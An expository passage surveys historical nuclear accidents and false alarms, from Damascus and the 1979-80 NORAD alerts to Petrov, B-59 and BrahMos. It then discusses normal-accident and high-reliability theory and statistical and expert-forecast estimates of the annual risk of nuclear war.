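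**Damascus, 1980.** On 18 September 1980 an airman dropped a heavy socket down the silo of a Titan II missile near Damascus, Arkansas. The socket pierced a fuel tank, and more than eight hours later the missile exploded. The blast killed one airman, injured 21 other people and threw the warhead out of the silo. The warhead did not explode or leak plutonium. Schlosser, whose *Command and Control* (2013) describes the accident in detail, doubts the Air Force's assurance that a nuclear explosion was impossible.

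Sandia also doubted such assurances. In the mid-1970s its specialists found that they could not calculate how unsafe some weapons would be in a fire or crash. They named four that needed urgent attention, including the B53 bomb, a close relative of the Titan's warhead. Senior officials decided that gradual improvement was acceptable because no accidental nuclear explosion had happened yet, reasoning that could have justified any level of risk until the first explosion.

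### False warnings in the United States

Four American command posts assessed missile warnings in 1979 and 1980. The North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), a joint US-Canadian command in Colorado, received data from every warning satellite and radar. Strategic Air Command headquarters in Nebraska, the Pentagon's command center and a backup center in Maryland received some sensor data directly and relied on NORAD for the rest. When something looked suspicious, duty officers held a missile display conference. A threat assessment conference brought in senior commanders. A missile attack conference would have brought in the president, but none had taken place by October 1980.

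On 9 November 1979, displays at all the main command posts showed a massive Soviet attack, including more than 200 missiles from submarines. Defense Secretary Harold Brown explained the episode to President Carter in a report attached to a White House memorandum, Odom (1979), *NORAD False Alarm*. A test scenario had entered the live warning system, and NORAD's staff could not immediately tell that it was false. Within a minute, officers at SAC and the Pentagon noticed that the satellites and radars, which were working normally, showed no launches. The threat assessment conference concluded in less than six minutes that the attack was not real. By then, ten fighters and the president's emergency command aircraft had been ordered into the air, and the command aircraft took off without the president.

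Popular accounts, including the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, say a technician mistakenly loaded a training tape. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) calls the "wrong tape" story a distortion. NORAD was testing its computers with software that simulated an attack, and the simulation somehow reached the regular displays. NORAD's commander later admitted his staff could not reproduce the failure.

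Accounts also differ on how far the alert spread. Kimball (2019) writes that American bomber and missile forces went on full alert. Brown told Carter that no nuclear-armed aircraft were activated and no nuclear forces were ordered to raise their readiness. Brown had a reason to reassure the president, but he wrote within two weeks of the event and had access to the records, so his version is more credible on this point.

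Sources link one famous anecdote to different false alarms. Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, recalled a 3 a.m. call from his military assistant, William Odom, who reported about 250 Soviet missiles and then 2,200. Brzezinski was about to call Carter when Odom called back to say that other warning systems showed nothing. The Archive placed this call in November 1979, whereas Kimball dates it to 3 June 1980. June fits better, because that alarm came before dawn in Washington and the November alarm came in midmorning.

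The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) describes one such call that Odom certainly received, on 3 October 1979. A radar in Oregon had reported a missile from a submarine, but it had detected part of an old rocket falling out of orbit. Odom told Brzezinski that he had wondered how to use the four or five minutes that remained.

**The chip failure of June 1980.** *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (Podvig, 2023) reconstructs the longest of these alarms from official accounts that disagree about several details. Times are Washington local time, in the early morning of 3 June.

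| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:25 | SAC's display shows 2 submarine missiles, then 200 |
| 2:27 | SAC orders bomber crews to board and start their engines |
| 2:28 | NORAD reports that no sensor has detected an attack |
| 2:29 | SAC's crews receive a new order, probably to shut down their engines but stay aboard |
| 2:31 | SAC's display shows 2,020 land-based missiles |
| 2:37 | The Pentagon's display shows 200 submarine missiles |
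| 2:39 | The Pentagon calls a missile display conference |
| 2:40 | NORAD assesses the information as false |
| 2:49 | The Pentagon calls a threat assessment conference |
| 2:51 | The Pacific Command's airborne command post takes off |
| 2:54 | NORAD formally declares that there is no attack |
| 2:58 | SAC ends its alert |

The officers concluded that the data were wrong because the sensors showed nothing, the numbers followed no sensible pattern, and displays at different command posts showed different attacks. At one point a display listed 220 missiles as having already landed.

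Investigators traced the fault to a chip costing less than 50 cents. NORAD constantly tested its lines to the other posts by sending a message in the format of a real attack report, with zeros for the number of missiles. The chip replaced some zeros with twos. NORAD's staff could not see what was being sent, so their displays looked normal while SAC's officers saw an attack. Some details remain unexplained. Inserting twos would not produce the figure of 9,000 missiles that briefly appeared at the backup center on 28 May, and Brown told Carter that NORAD could not make the suspected chip fail again in tests.

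On 6 June NORAD ran the system in the same configuration to find the fault, and the false attack reappeared. SAC again ordered its crews to start their engines. Officers at the Pentagon ended their conference after four minutes, but SAC waited another 13 minutes to end its alert.

Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had not come close to nuclear war in June 1980, because people had evaluated the data correctly and an attack would have required many more decisions. They called SAC's order to the crews prudent. In 1985, however, Congress's auditors at the GAO testified that the forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions." The GAO's 1981 report, *NORAD's Missile Warning System*, had attributed the system's shortcomings to poor management and unsuitable computers.

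Hart and Goldwater have the better case on the question of war. Starting an engine is reversible, and nobody asked the president for a decision. But their confidence in human judgment needs qualifying. Podvig sees no good reason for the Pentagon to have called a more serious conference at 2:49, nine minutes after NORAD had assessed the data as false. He is harsher about SAC's conduct on 6 June, when everybody knew the system was producing errors. The officers kept following their procedures for responding to an attack after they had stopped believing there was one.

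NORAD later changed the test message so that it no longer resembled an attack report and installed a display of its own outgoing messages. Under most conditions, SAC's duty officer now had to compare NORAD's data with the direct sensor data before alerting the crews. No one had made these simple changes after the November 1979 false alarm.

### False warnings in the Soviet Union and Russia

**The satellite alarm of September 1983.** Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported one American missile launch and then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov commanded the bunker near Moscow that checked such warnings. He judged the alarm false because he thought the United States would begin a war with a massive attack, not five missiles. According to Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm*, he also distrusted the new satellites, and ground radars showed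 nothing unusual.

Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, think the satellite probably saw sunlight reflected from high clouds. Near the autumn equinox, the sun, the satellite and an American missile field in Montana lined up so that the clouds could reflect sunlight toward the satellite. Satellites were supposed to give about 30 minutes' warning and radars about 15, so real missiles would have appeared on radar about 15 minutes after launch. The Soviet Union soon added a satellite with a different viewing angle.

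Petrov showed good judgment, but whether he prevented a nuclear war is much less certain. According to a Chatham House account, the alarm could very easily have led to nuclear retaliation, because relations were so bad and both arsenals were ready to launch. But Petrov had no authority to launch anything, and several higher command centers would have assessed the warning before Soviet leaders acted on it. Podvig has since said that standard Soviet and Russian procedure was to wait for actual nuclear explosions on home territory. If so, even a confirmed alarm would at most have made the forces readier to retaliate. In their joint article, however, Forden and colleagues called the launch arrangements of the time unclear. A Soviet alert in the autumn of 1983 would also have been dangerous in itself.

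On 25 January 1995, Russian radar operators detected what looked like an American Trident submarine missile rising from the Norwegian coast. It was a rocket carrying instruments to study the northern lights. Norway had announced the launch a month earlier, but the news had not reached the radar crew, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Norwegian Rocket Incident (The Black Brant Scare)* (2022). A single missile could still seem a real threat because Russian officers feared that one high-altitude nuclear explosion might blind their radars before a larger attack. Most accounts say the operators realized within minutes that the rocket was heading away from Russia, though one Russian newspaper says the episode lasted about half an hour.

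President Boris Yeltsin announced soon afterwards that he had used his "nuclear briefcase" for the first time. The device links a Russian president to his commanders. A former CIA official called the episode the most dangerous moment of the missile age. Russia Matters' *This Week in History* (2020) includes both such judgments and Russian accounts that describe a routine check. A Moscow newspaper suggested within days that Yeltsin, whose army was doing badly in Chechnya, wanted to remind the West of his arsenal.

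In 2005, Podvig wrote in PONARS Eurasia's *Reducing the Risk of Accidental Launch* that the alarm seemed to have gone all the way up the chain of command. By 2020 he thought it highly unlikely that the alarm had reached Yeltsin that day, found it plausible that officials had staged the briefcase scene the next day, and rated the danger at about 3 out of 10. Russia has never officially disclosed the details. His later assessment is more persuasive, because the alarming version depends heavily on the word of Yeltsin, who benefited from it.

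### Acts that leaders misread or did not control

**Submarine B-59, October 1962.** During the Cuban missile crisis, the Soviet Union sent four submarines with nuclear torpedoes toward Cuba. Lewis and colleagues report that each carried three, but according to other accounts B-59 had only one. On 27 October, American ships pursued B-59 for hours and dropped practice depth charges, small explosives meant to signal that it should surface. The United States had told Moscow about these signals, but Moscow had not told the submarine crews. B-59's crew also could not reach their superiors.

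The best-known account is by Vadim Orlov, who was aboard, and appears in Mozgovoi (2002), *The Cuban Samba of the Quartet of Foxtrots*. Orlov recalled Captain Valentin Savitsky shouting that they would "blast them now," even if they died. In Orlov's account, Savitsky then controlled his anger, consulted two other officers, Vasili Arkhipov and Ivan Maslennikov, and decided to surface. Orlov also said that Savitsky ordered the crew to ready the nuclear torpedo, a claim the National Security Archive calls controversial.

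Arkhipov described a different moment of danger in a 1997 talk. According to History News Network, the submarine was on the surface, and American planes were flying 20 to 30 meters above it, using searchlights and firing their cannons. The glare blinded Savitsky, the captain. Arkhipov feared that Savitsky might instinctively order a dive, after which nobody aboard would have asked whether the planes were firing at the submarine or around it. In the talk, Arkhipov played down his own part and avoided the question of the torpedo.

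Both recollections support the conclusion that exhausted officers, cut off from Moscow, thought a war might have begun and had a nuclear weapon they could physically fire. The officers seem to have held back because they discussed the decision and Savitsky calmed down. Neither recollection describes a formal vote or veto, although in the popular version Arkhipov saved the world by refusing to consent to a launch.

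**The stray U-2.** That same day, Captain Charles Maultsby was flying an American U-2 spy plane near the North Pole to collect air samples from a Soviet nuclear test. The northern lights made it hard to navigate by the stars, and he strayed over eastern Siberia at about 8 a.m. Alaskan time. Soviet fighters chased him for 300 miles until they had to refuel. After roughly an hour and a half he was almost out of fuel, and eventually glided clear of Soviet airspace.

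The United States sent two F-102 fighters to escort him. Because of the crisis, the fighters carried nuclear-tipped air-to-air missiles. Only the president could authorize their use, but each pilot was alone in his cockpit and could fire them. Sagan writes that the pilots' discipline was the only remaining control. A shot at a Soviet fighter could have been an unauthorized use of a nuclear weapon.

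That discipline was never tested, because the American and Soviet fighters never met. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara did not learn that the plane was missing until after 9:40, too late to influence much. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, complained to President Kennedy that his forces could easily have mistaken the U-2 for a nuclear bomber. How close they came to doing so is unknown. The Air Force still classified its records of the flight as top secret in 2008, and the journalist Michael Dobbs had to work out the route from a map he found in the National Archives, according to the National Security Archive (2008).

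NATO staffs practiced the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons in the **Able Archer 83** exercise from 7 to 11 November 1983, six weeks after Petrov's alarm. Soviet air units in East Germany and Poland went to higher readiness. Lieutenant General Leonard Perroots, an American intelligence officer in Germany, advised against raising NATO's alert in response, and the exercise ended on schedule.

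Historians disagree about how much danger there was. A 1984 US intelligence estimate concluded that Soviet leaders had not expected an imminent war. In 1990 a presidential advisory board concluded that the Soviet fear had been real and that the United States might have put relations on a hair trigger without realizing it. Nate Jones, who obtained many of the declassified documents, largely shares the board's view. Simon Miles, in *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020), uses Eastern bloc records to argue that Soviet intelligence followed the exercise well enough to know it was an exercise.

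The Soviet readiness measures during Able Archer are well documented, but a government might take the same measures whether it feared an attack that week or was merely being cautious. Evidence of what Soviet leaders said to one another in those five days would settle the question, but it is mostly unavailable. Able Archer is therefore a possible near miss, and it should carry less weight than Goldsboro, where engineers could examine the bombs.

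### Handling and launch errors

**Minot, 2007.** In August 2007, airmen at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota loaded six nuclear-armed cruise missiles onto a B-52, believing they carried dummy warheads. The crew flew the bomber to Louisiana without knowing it carried nuclear weapons. No one realized the warheads were missing for about 36 hours, until ground staff in Louisiana noticed them. Nobody had prepared the missiles for launch, so a nuclear explosion was very unlikely. Custody failed because several groups had each skipped a check that would have revealed the mistake. The Air Force's two top leaders lost their jobs in 2008, after a further inquiry into nuclear parts that the service had accidentally sent to Taiwan.

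On 9 March 2022 India accidentally fired a BrahMos cruise missile, which flew about 124 kilometers into Pakistan and crashed near the town of Mian Channu. The flight lasted about seven minutes. The missile had no live warhead and killed nobody. India acknowledged the launch two days later and blamed a technical malfunction during routine maintenance. Pakistan demanded a joint investigation, but India refused. In August the Indian Air Force dismissed three officers for departing from standard procedures, which suggests that people were at least as much at fault as equipment.

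No nuclear weapon was involved, so the episode is a near miss only if Pakistan might have mistaken the missile for an attack and responded. Pakistani officers tracked it on radar but could not tell during its flight what it carried. The border was fairly quiet at the time, and they did not retaliate. The same launch during the fighting of May 2025 would have been much harder to recognize as a mistake.

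No government has disclosed a false warning since 2022 as serious as those of 1979, 1980 or 1983. The two best-documented events of this period both occurred in 2024. In January, the British submarine HMS Vanguard test-fired a Trident missile without live warheads, and the missile fell into the sea nearby. In May, Ukrainian drones damaged a Russian early-warning radar at Armavir. Ukraine may have attacked the radar because it could detect Ukrainian weapons, but Russia also uses it to watch for nuclear missiles. Such attacks could lead to inadvertent escalation, though Russia made no visible nuclear response to this one.

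### What stopped the events

| Case | Main reason it went no further | What else helped |
|---|---|---|
| Goldsboro | Engineered safety | Chance damage to the second bomb's switch |
| Palomares and Thule | Engineered safety | |
| Damascus | Engineered safety, perhaps with luck | |
| November 1979 | Independent sensors | |
| June 1980 | Independent sensors | Implausible data, which made officers doubtful |
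| September 1983 | Human doubt | No confirmation from radar, several higher command centers |
| Norwegian rocket | Further tracking | Political calm |
| B-59 | Discussion among the officers | Savitsky regained his temper |
| Stray U-2 | Chance | Restraint in Moscow and Washington |
| Able Archer | Disputed | Perroots's advice, the exercise's planned end |
| Minot | Ground staff noticed | Missiles not prepared for launch |
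| BrahMos | No live warhead | Pakistani restraint, political calm |

Engineered safety features have the best record in the weapon accidents, and engineers can improve them after each one. Independent sensors were the most reliable safeguard against false warnings. In both American false alarms, computers or communications failed while the satellites and radars kept reporting correctly. The 1983 alarm was harder to assess because the sensor itself was wrong and radar confirmation would take longer.

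Officers were best able to recognize a false alarm when the apparent attack was implausible. Petrov saw only five missiles, and SAC's officers saw numbers that kept changing. The November 1979 simulation was designed to be realistic, and officers recognized it as false because the sensors showed no launch. A more convincing error, or one that affected both kinds of sensor, would have given the officers much less reason for doubt.

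Political calm probably helped in 1995 and 2022. Its role in 1979 is less clear. The Union of Concerned Scientists lists low tension as one reason officers doubted the warning, but the National Security Archive describes Soviet-American relations as already difficult. There was no such calm in 1962 or 1983. Sagan argues that the false alerts of 1979 and 1980 could have been more dangerous during a crisis or alongside a real Soviet missile test. The overlap with a test was plausible, since a Soviet submarine training launch in March 1980 had on its own caused a threat assessment conference less than three months before the chip failed.

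### How much is missing from the record

Eight of the 13 cases described here are failures of American weapons, aircraft or warning systems. Three are Soviet or Russian, one is Indian, and Able Archer involved both NATO and the Soviet Union. The imbalance is greatest among weapon accidents, all four of which are American. Lewis and colleagues, who omit such accidents, list six cases involving the Soviet Union or Russia and four involving the United States.

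Part of the difference is probably real, because the United States spent years flying complete hydrogen bombs around the world. But much of it reflects how much each country discloses. American researchers can request secret documents and sue when agencies refuse, Congress holds inquiries, and retired officials write memoirs. Several Soviet submarines sank with nuclear weapons aboard, yet Moscow has published nothing comparable to Sandia's study of Goldsboro. Little is publicly known about incidents in China or North Korea, and Lewis and colleagues warn against taking that as a sign of safety.

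Even the American record has large gaps. Before June 1980, NORAD kept no count of false messages caused by computer or communications failures, although its staff thought they occurred two or three times a year. The public did not learn of the false alert of 28 May 1980 until 2012, and Sandia's detailed findings on Goldsboro took 53 years to appear. Because disclosure can take decades, the fact that no serious false warning since 2022 is publicly known is weak evidence that none has occurred.

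## What near misses can tell us about the probability of disaster

People draw opposite conclusions from the near misses since 1945. Some think the safeguards worked, because when bombers crashed or alarms went off, a switch, a second sensor or a sensible officer prevented disaster each time. Others think the safeguards often failed and luck prevented disaster. *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* (Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, 2018) cites a study on each side. Lewis and colleagues argue that many incidents came quite close to nuclear war, while the French analyst Bruno Tertrais argues that none has since the Second World War. American defense secretaries have disagreed too. Joseph Hatfield, in *Armed Forces Journal*, contrasts Robert McNamara's remark that "we lucked out" in the Cuban missile crisis with Donald Rumsfeld's denial that luck won the Cold War.

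Most of this disagreement is about what would have happened if one more thing had gone wrong, which documents can rarely settle.

### Normal accidents and high reliability

The sociologist Charles Perrow set out normal accident theory in *Normal Accidents* (1984), after studying the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant. He argued that serious accidents are bound to happen eventually in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. In a complex system, parts can affect one another in ways that the designers did not foresee and the operators cannot see. In a tightly coupled system, each failure leads quickly to the next, leaving little time or slack to intervene. Perrow called such accidents "normal" because they follow from the system's design, not because they are common. At Three Mile Island, a valve stuck open, but a light in the control room showed only that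 the signal to close it had been sent. The operators believed the valve was shut, misjudged how much water was in the reactor and cut back the emergency cooling.

Nuclear forces can have both properties. Before June 1980, nobody at NORAD had foreseen what a faulty chip could do to a routine test message. The coupling was looser in that incident, because bomber crews who had started their engines could shut them down again, but nobody can recall a ballistic missile after launch.

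In the 1980s Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts, Gene Rochlin and others at the University of California, Berkeley, studied why some hazardous organizations have so few accidents. They looked at aircraft carriers, air traffic control and an electricity company, and their work became known as high-reliability theory. They attributed the low number of accidents to leaders who put safety ahead of output, backups for parts and people that fail, constant training, and a habit of learning from mistakes. They also credited the practice of letting junior staff act when they see danger, as on a carrier, where even a low-ranking sailor can halt a landing.

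### Sagan's test on American nuclear forces

Scott Sagan compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety*. He chose to study American nuclear forces, a case that should have favored high-reliability theory because they had generous budgets, strict discipline and no accidental nuclear explosions. The archives should show few dangerous incidents and prompt corrections after each if that theory was right, or backups that caused new problems and commanders who never learned of them if Perrow was right.

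Sagan found more incidents of the kind Perrow would expect. During the Cuban crisis, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, probably a bear, and set off a sabotage alarm. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, the wrong alarm sounded, which was the signal for nuclear-armed fighters to take off, and an officer had to drive onto the runway to stop them. The next day, a crew in California launched a long-planned test missile from a base where other missiles had just received nuclear warheads. Nobody seems to have considered how the launch might look to Moscow. The bomber that watched the Thule radar was a backup meant to prevent misunderstanding, but its crash could have caused one. Sagan also found that organizational interests got in the way of learning, because officers had reasons to hide embarrassing incidents or blame individuals for them.

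La Porte replied in *A Strawman Speaks Up* (1994) that his group had described how certain organizations achieve unusually good records, and had never claimed that good practices could make accidents impossible. This correction is fair, but it leaves high-reliability theory with no definite prediction about nuclear weapons. Perrow's theory has a similar weakness, since a near miss supports it and a clean record can always mean that the accident has not happened yet. The sociologist Andrew Hopkins objected in *The Limits of Normal Accident Theory* (1999) that the theory's two central concepts were too vague to measure.

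Sagan provides strong evidence that dangerous incidents were more common, and commanders understood them less well, than official assurances suggested. His evidence is weaker on how likely any of them was to end in disaster, because none of the cases he studied did. Much of it also comes from the 1950s and 1960s. Since then the United States has ended airborne alert, fitted more weapons with coded locks, and redesigned warheads so that a fire should disable the firing system before it can set off the explosives.

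### The argument about luck

Political scientist Benoît Pelopidas argues in *Power, luck, and scholarly responsibility at the end of the world(s)* (2020) that political and military leaders have long acknowledged luck, but scholarship has not accounted for it. Roughly, he counts an outcome as lucky if people's efforts to control events failed or cannot explain it. According to the Wilson Center's *Retrospective Illusions?*, he bases the case for luck in the 1962 Cuban missile crisis on three kinds of evidence: leaders had missing or false information, the weapons had limited safety, and the president had limited control over them.

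Kennedy and Khrushchev did not fully control the Cuban missile crisis, since neither could direct a submarine that was out of contact with Moscow. Pelopidas's *The unbearable lightness of luck* (2017) argues that overconfidence in control is dangerous, and a government that credits its own skill for a lucky escape may well take a bigger risk next time.

Luck is less useful as a measure of risk. A driver who runs a red light unharmed and a person who survives Russian roulette are both lucky, but the driver may have faced a danger of one in a hundred and the other person one in six. Luck can also be hard to separate from a safeguard. Arkhipov was aboard B-59 by chance, in that he could have sailed on another submarine, but a captain who talks to senior colleagues before firing is doing what any navy would want.

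### What 81 years without a disaster prove

Suppose the chance of nuclear war is the same every year, p, and no year affects another. The chance of n years without a war is then (1 − p)^n. The highest p that leaves at least a 5 percent chance of such a record is the 95 percent upper bound:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. About 81 years have passed since August 1945, so the bound is 3/81, or 3.7 percent a year. The same bound applies separately to accidental nuclear explosions, since there have been none of those either.

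| Annual probability | Chance of 81 years without a disaster | Chance of at least one in the next 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| 3.7% | 5% | 98% |
| 1% | 44% | 63% |
| 0.1% | 92% | 10% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 1% |

The record is strong evidence against the first row but fits the other three. Someone who once thought 1 percent and 0.1 percent equally likely should now favor 0.1 percent by only about two to one. Even a 0.1 percent risk adds up over the long term, as Bunn (2026) points out in *Reducing the Risk of Nuclear War*.

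In an essay for the Nuclear Age Peace Foundation, Stanford electrical engineer Martin Hellman compares nuclear deterrence to a flying maneuver that is 99.9 percent safe. A pilot who tried it 100 times would have a 90 percent chance of surviving and, having survived, might conclude that it was harmless.

The assumption of constant risk is wrong, since October 1962 was far more dangerous than most months. The bound therefore limits only the average risk over the whole period, and the risk in a bad year could be much higher.

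The same calculation works with accidents in place of years. A commission of the medical journal *The Lancet* counted 22 nuclear weapon accidents and 21 close calls between 1948 and 2010, according to Common Dreams' *'Malicious Use' of AI, Nuclear War Pose Extinction Threat to Humanity*. If none of the 22 accidents caused a nuclear explosion, the upper bound on the chance of one is about 13 percent per accident. An engineer who knows the weapon's design may have good reason to estimate a far lower chance, but the count alone doesn't justify a lower estimate. Any accidents in which the fissile material was stored apart from the bomb could not have caused a nuclear explosion, and excluding them would raise the bound.

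### Whether survival biases the record

A nuclear war that killed everyone would leave nobody to observe it, so people can only observe a past without such a war, however high the risk was. Baum and colleagues give this as one reason to think the true risk is higher than the historical frequency suggests. Estimating the risk from the historical record alone is a form of survivorship bias, the error of judging only from the cases that survived a selection.

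Suppose 1,000 planets each have a 1 percent annual risk of nuclear war, another 1,000 each have a 0.1 percent risk, and any nuclear war kills everyone on the planet. After 81 years, people remain on about 440 planets in the first group and 920 in the second. Historians on all of these planets find no nuclear war in their past, so it may seem that they can learn nothing about the risk from that record.

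One reply is that a historian who doesn't know which kind of planet she lives on should still favor the safer kind by about two to one, because roughly twice as many of those planets have survived. She would have reached the same conclusion by ignoring the objection. The philosopher Teruji Thomas argues in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024) that our inability to observe our own extinction does not bias estimates drawn from history. Defenders of the objection can answer that the historian could not have found herself on a dead planet, so her being alive is no evidence for either kind. The dispute depends on whether one's own existence counts as evidence, which philosophers still disagree about.

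A simpler reply is that few of these disasters would have killed everyone. Millions of Americans would have survived an explosion in North Carolina and remembered it. Even a large nuclear war would probably have left some people to record it. The objection therefore applies fully only to extinction, partly to wars that kill much of humanity, and hardly at all to a single accidental explosion.

Secrecy keeps many close calls off the public record, which is a more ordinary source of bias and probably a more important one. Bennett thinks a fuller list could help set a lower bound on the risk, although that would also require agreement on how dangerous each case was.

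### Multiplying alarms by the chance of launch

Near misses promise more information than a row of years without a war. The basic method is a multiplication:

annual risk = serious alarms per year × chance that a serious alarm ends in launch

Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, use American figures for 1977 to 1983. In those seven years, duty officers held 999 missile display conferences, between 43 and 255 a year. They held six threat assessment conferences, the next level up, with two in each of three years and none in the other four. If only the higher-level conferences count as serious alarms, the rate is 0.86 a year.

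| Chance that a serious alarm ends in launch | Annual risk | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 8.6% | 12 years |
| 1 in 100 | 0.86% | about 120 years |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.086% | about 1,200 years |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.00086% | about 120,000 years |

The number of alarms comes from records, but the chance that an alarm leads to a launch is close to a guess, and the estimated probability of disaster depends mainly on that chance. Six alarms without a launch are compatible, at the 95 percent confidence level, with any chance up to about 39 percent per alarm.

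A longer list of alarms would not give a tighter bound on the yearly chance of a launch than counting the years without one. Suppose serious alarms had continued at the same rate for 50 years, producing about 43 alarms and no launch. The upper bound on the chance of a launch per alarm would fall to about 7 percent. At 0.86 alarms a year, that is 6 percent a year, the same bound the 3/n rule gives for 50 years without counting alarms. To improve on that bound, an analyst needs evidence about how close each alarm came to causing a launch.

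Barrett and colleagues know of no American alarm that led to a missile attack conference, the level at which the president joins. That suggests the chance of launch was low in ordinary times. But this record is a poor guide to the risk in a crisis, when officers might pass on weaker signals and a president might be more willing to believe them.

### Models of the path to war

Hellman tried to get around the shortage of data in *Risk Analysis of Nuclear Deterrence* (2008) by dividing the path to war into smaller steps. Hellman (2012), in *Nuclear Weapons, Risk and Hope*, describes the four he used: an event that could start a crisis over Cuba, the crisis itself, the first use of a nuclear weapon, and escalation to full-scale war. He multiplied the yearly rate of the first by the chance of each later step:

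0.06 × 0.33 × (0.1 to 0.5) × (0.1 to 0.5) = 0.02 to 0.5 percent a year

Hellman took the first two numbers from history. He counted three possible starting events in 50 years, one of which became a crisis. The other two were the Reagan administration's threat of a new blockade of Cuba and NATO's plans for missile defenses in Eastern Europe. Baum and colleagues object that he might have counted one event or five if history had gone slightly differently. There is no historical record for the last two numbers, so Hellman used a range.

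Hellman regards the result as a lower bound because it covers only one way for deterrence to fail. He equates it with the danger of living among 200 to 5,000 nuclear power plants. Leaving out other routes to war makes the estimate too low, but if the real chance of nuclear use in such a crisis were 1 percent, his minimum of 10 percent would make it too high. The result is therefore not certain to be a lower bound.

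Hellman later raised his estimate. In *Sixty Years After the Cuban Missile Crisis* (2022), he likened the risk before Russia's invasion of Ukraine to playing Russian roulette once every 15 years, and the risk during the war to playing once a year. With a six-chambered gun, that means about 1 percent a year before the invasion and 17 percent a year during the war. Even at 17 percent, the chance of getting through three years without a disaster would be 58 percent, so three years without one would be only weak evidence against his estimate.

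Barrett and colleagues estimated the chance that the United States or Russia would launch because of a false alarm. They mapped the combinations of events that could lead to such a launch in a diagram called a fault tree, then calculated the probability 10,000 times with different values for the uncertain inputs. The average was 2 percent a year and the median 0.9 percent, and 90 percent of the results fell between 0.02 and 7 percent. When they assumed that neither country would launch outside a crisis, the average fell to 1 percent and the median to 0.3 percent.

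Crises therefore account for about half the average risk in the main version, although the two countries would be in crisis less than 0.2 percent of the time. This is because low-level alarms are far more common than serious ones, and the assumption is that during a crisis, a low-level alarm may count as a sign of attack if officers cannot explain it before time runs out.

The weakest part of the model is its estimate of how likely a leader is to launch on a false alarm. Barrett and colleagues begin by treating every probability from 0 to 100 percent as equally likely, then adjust for the n known cases in which a leader considered launching and did not. The average of the adjusted values is 1/(n + 2). They knew of one such case, the Norwegian rocket incident of 1995, which gives an average of 1 in 3. Podvig now thinks the alarm probably never reached Yeltsin. That would be reassuring, but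 it would leave no known cases and so raise the estimate to 1 in 2.

Barrett and colleagues say that this part of their method has obvious shortcomings and that readers should give more weight to ranges and trends than to particular values. They also checked their averages against 37 years without such a war, but that record only gives an upper bound of 8 percent a year, so almost any model would pass the check.

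The model is more useful for comparing remedies. If both countries credibly kept their missile submarines farther from each other's coasts, leaders would have more time to decide, and the median risk would fall from 0.9 to 0.3 percent. Keeping both forces at lower alert half the time would reduce it to 0.5 percent. These figures don't include any effect on the risk of deliberate attack. An analysis from the Hudson Institute describes a tension between the dangers of accidental war and deliberate attack, and critics of lower alert levels fear that they would make a deliberate attack more likely.

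Baum and colleagues widened the model to 14 scenarios and collected 60 historical incidents. In one group of scenarios, a state knowingly strikes first after a crisis or a conventional war, and in the other, it strikes because it wrongly believes it is already under nuclear attack. Baum and colleagues chose not to calculate a probability, because doing so would have taken considerable guesswork and experts disagree about how close the incidents came to war. That choice was reasonable, given how much the earlier estimates depend on guesses.

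### Expert forecasts

Another approach is to ask people for their overall judgment. The Belfer Center's *Risk of large-scale nuclear war* describes a survey of nuclear specialists and "superforecasters," people with unusually accurate records in predicting world events. They estimated the chance that nuclear weapons would kill at least 10 million people by 2045. The specialists' median estimate was 5 percent and the superforecasters' was 1 percent. The table spreads these probabilities evenly over about 20 years so that readers can compare them with the models' estimates, though each row concerns a different event.

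| Method | Event | Annual probability |
|---|---|---|
| Four-step chain | Full-scale war after a crisis like Cuba | 0.02–0.5% |
| Fault tree | US or Russian launch on a false alarm | 0.02–7% |
| Fault tree, no launch outside a crisis | The same | 0.001–5% |
| Specialists' median | At least 10 million deaths | about 0.25% |
| Superforecasters' median | At least 10 million deaths | about 0.05% |

A median forecast does not show how much individual forecasters disagree. In March 2022, eight forecasters with excellent records estimated the chance that a Russian nuclear weapon would kill a person in London within a month. The highest estimate was 4 million times the lowest, according to figures in the Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025).

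Carnegie then ran three workshops with 36 specialists and forecasters. They read descriptions of invented crises between the United States and North Korea, Russia or China, each beginning with 25 deaths, and estimated the chance of moving from each level of violence to the next. For one Chinese scenario, their estimates of the chance of all-out nuclear war differed by 20 orders of magnitude. Expertise made no difference to how likely participants thought escalation was.

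Part of the spread comes from multiplying the probabilities of several steps. Someone who gives each of five steps a 10 percent chance gets 1 in 100,000 for the whole path, but at 1 percent per step the result is 1 in 10 billion. The participants also disagreed about which path was most likely. Each person's figures usually implied one favored route to all-out war, with a probability of 70 to 75 percent, but the group had between five and eight different favorites for every scenario.

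Forecasters can learn when events show whether they were right. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, scored predictions experts made in 1988 and 1997 for as much as 25 years ahead. Specialists did better than generalists at predicting which states would get nuclear weapons, but not at predicting border changes. Forecasts of nuclear war are much harder to score because, as long as no war happens, forecasts of 1 percent and 0.001 percent look almost equally good.

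The Carnegie exercise produced one fairly consistent result. The participants' figures implied that if an opponent put its nuclear forces on alert, there was a 40 to 45 percent chance that fewer than 100 people had died by then. Carnegie concludes that governments should pay more attention to preventing early alerts, which they understand better than anything that might follow a nuclear strike.

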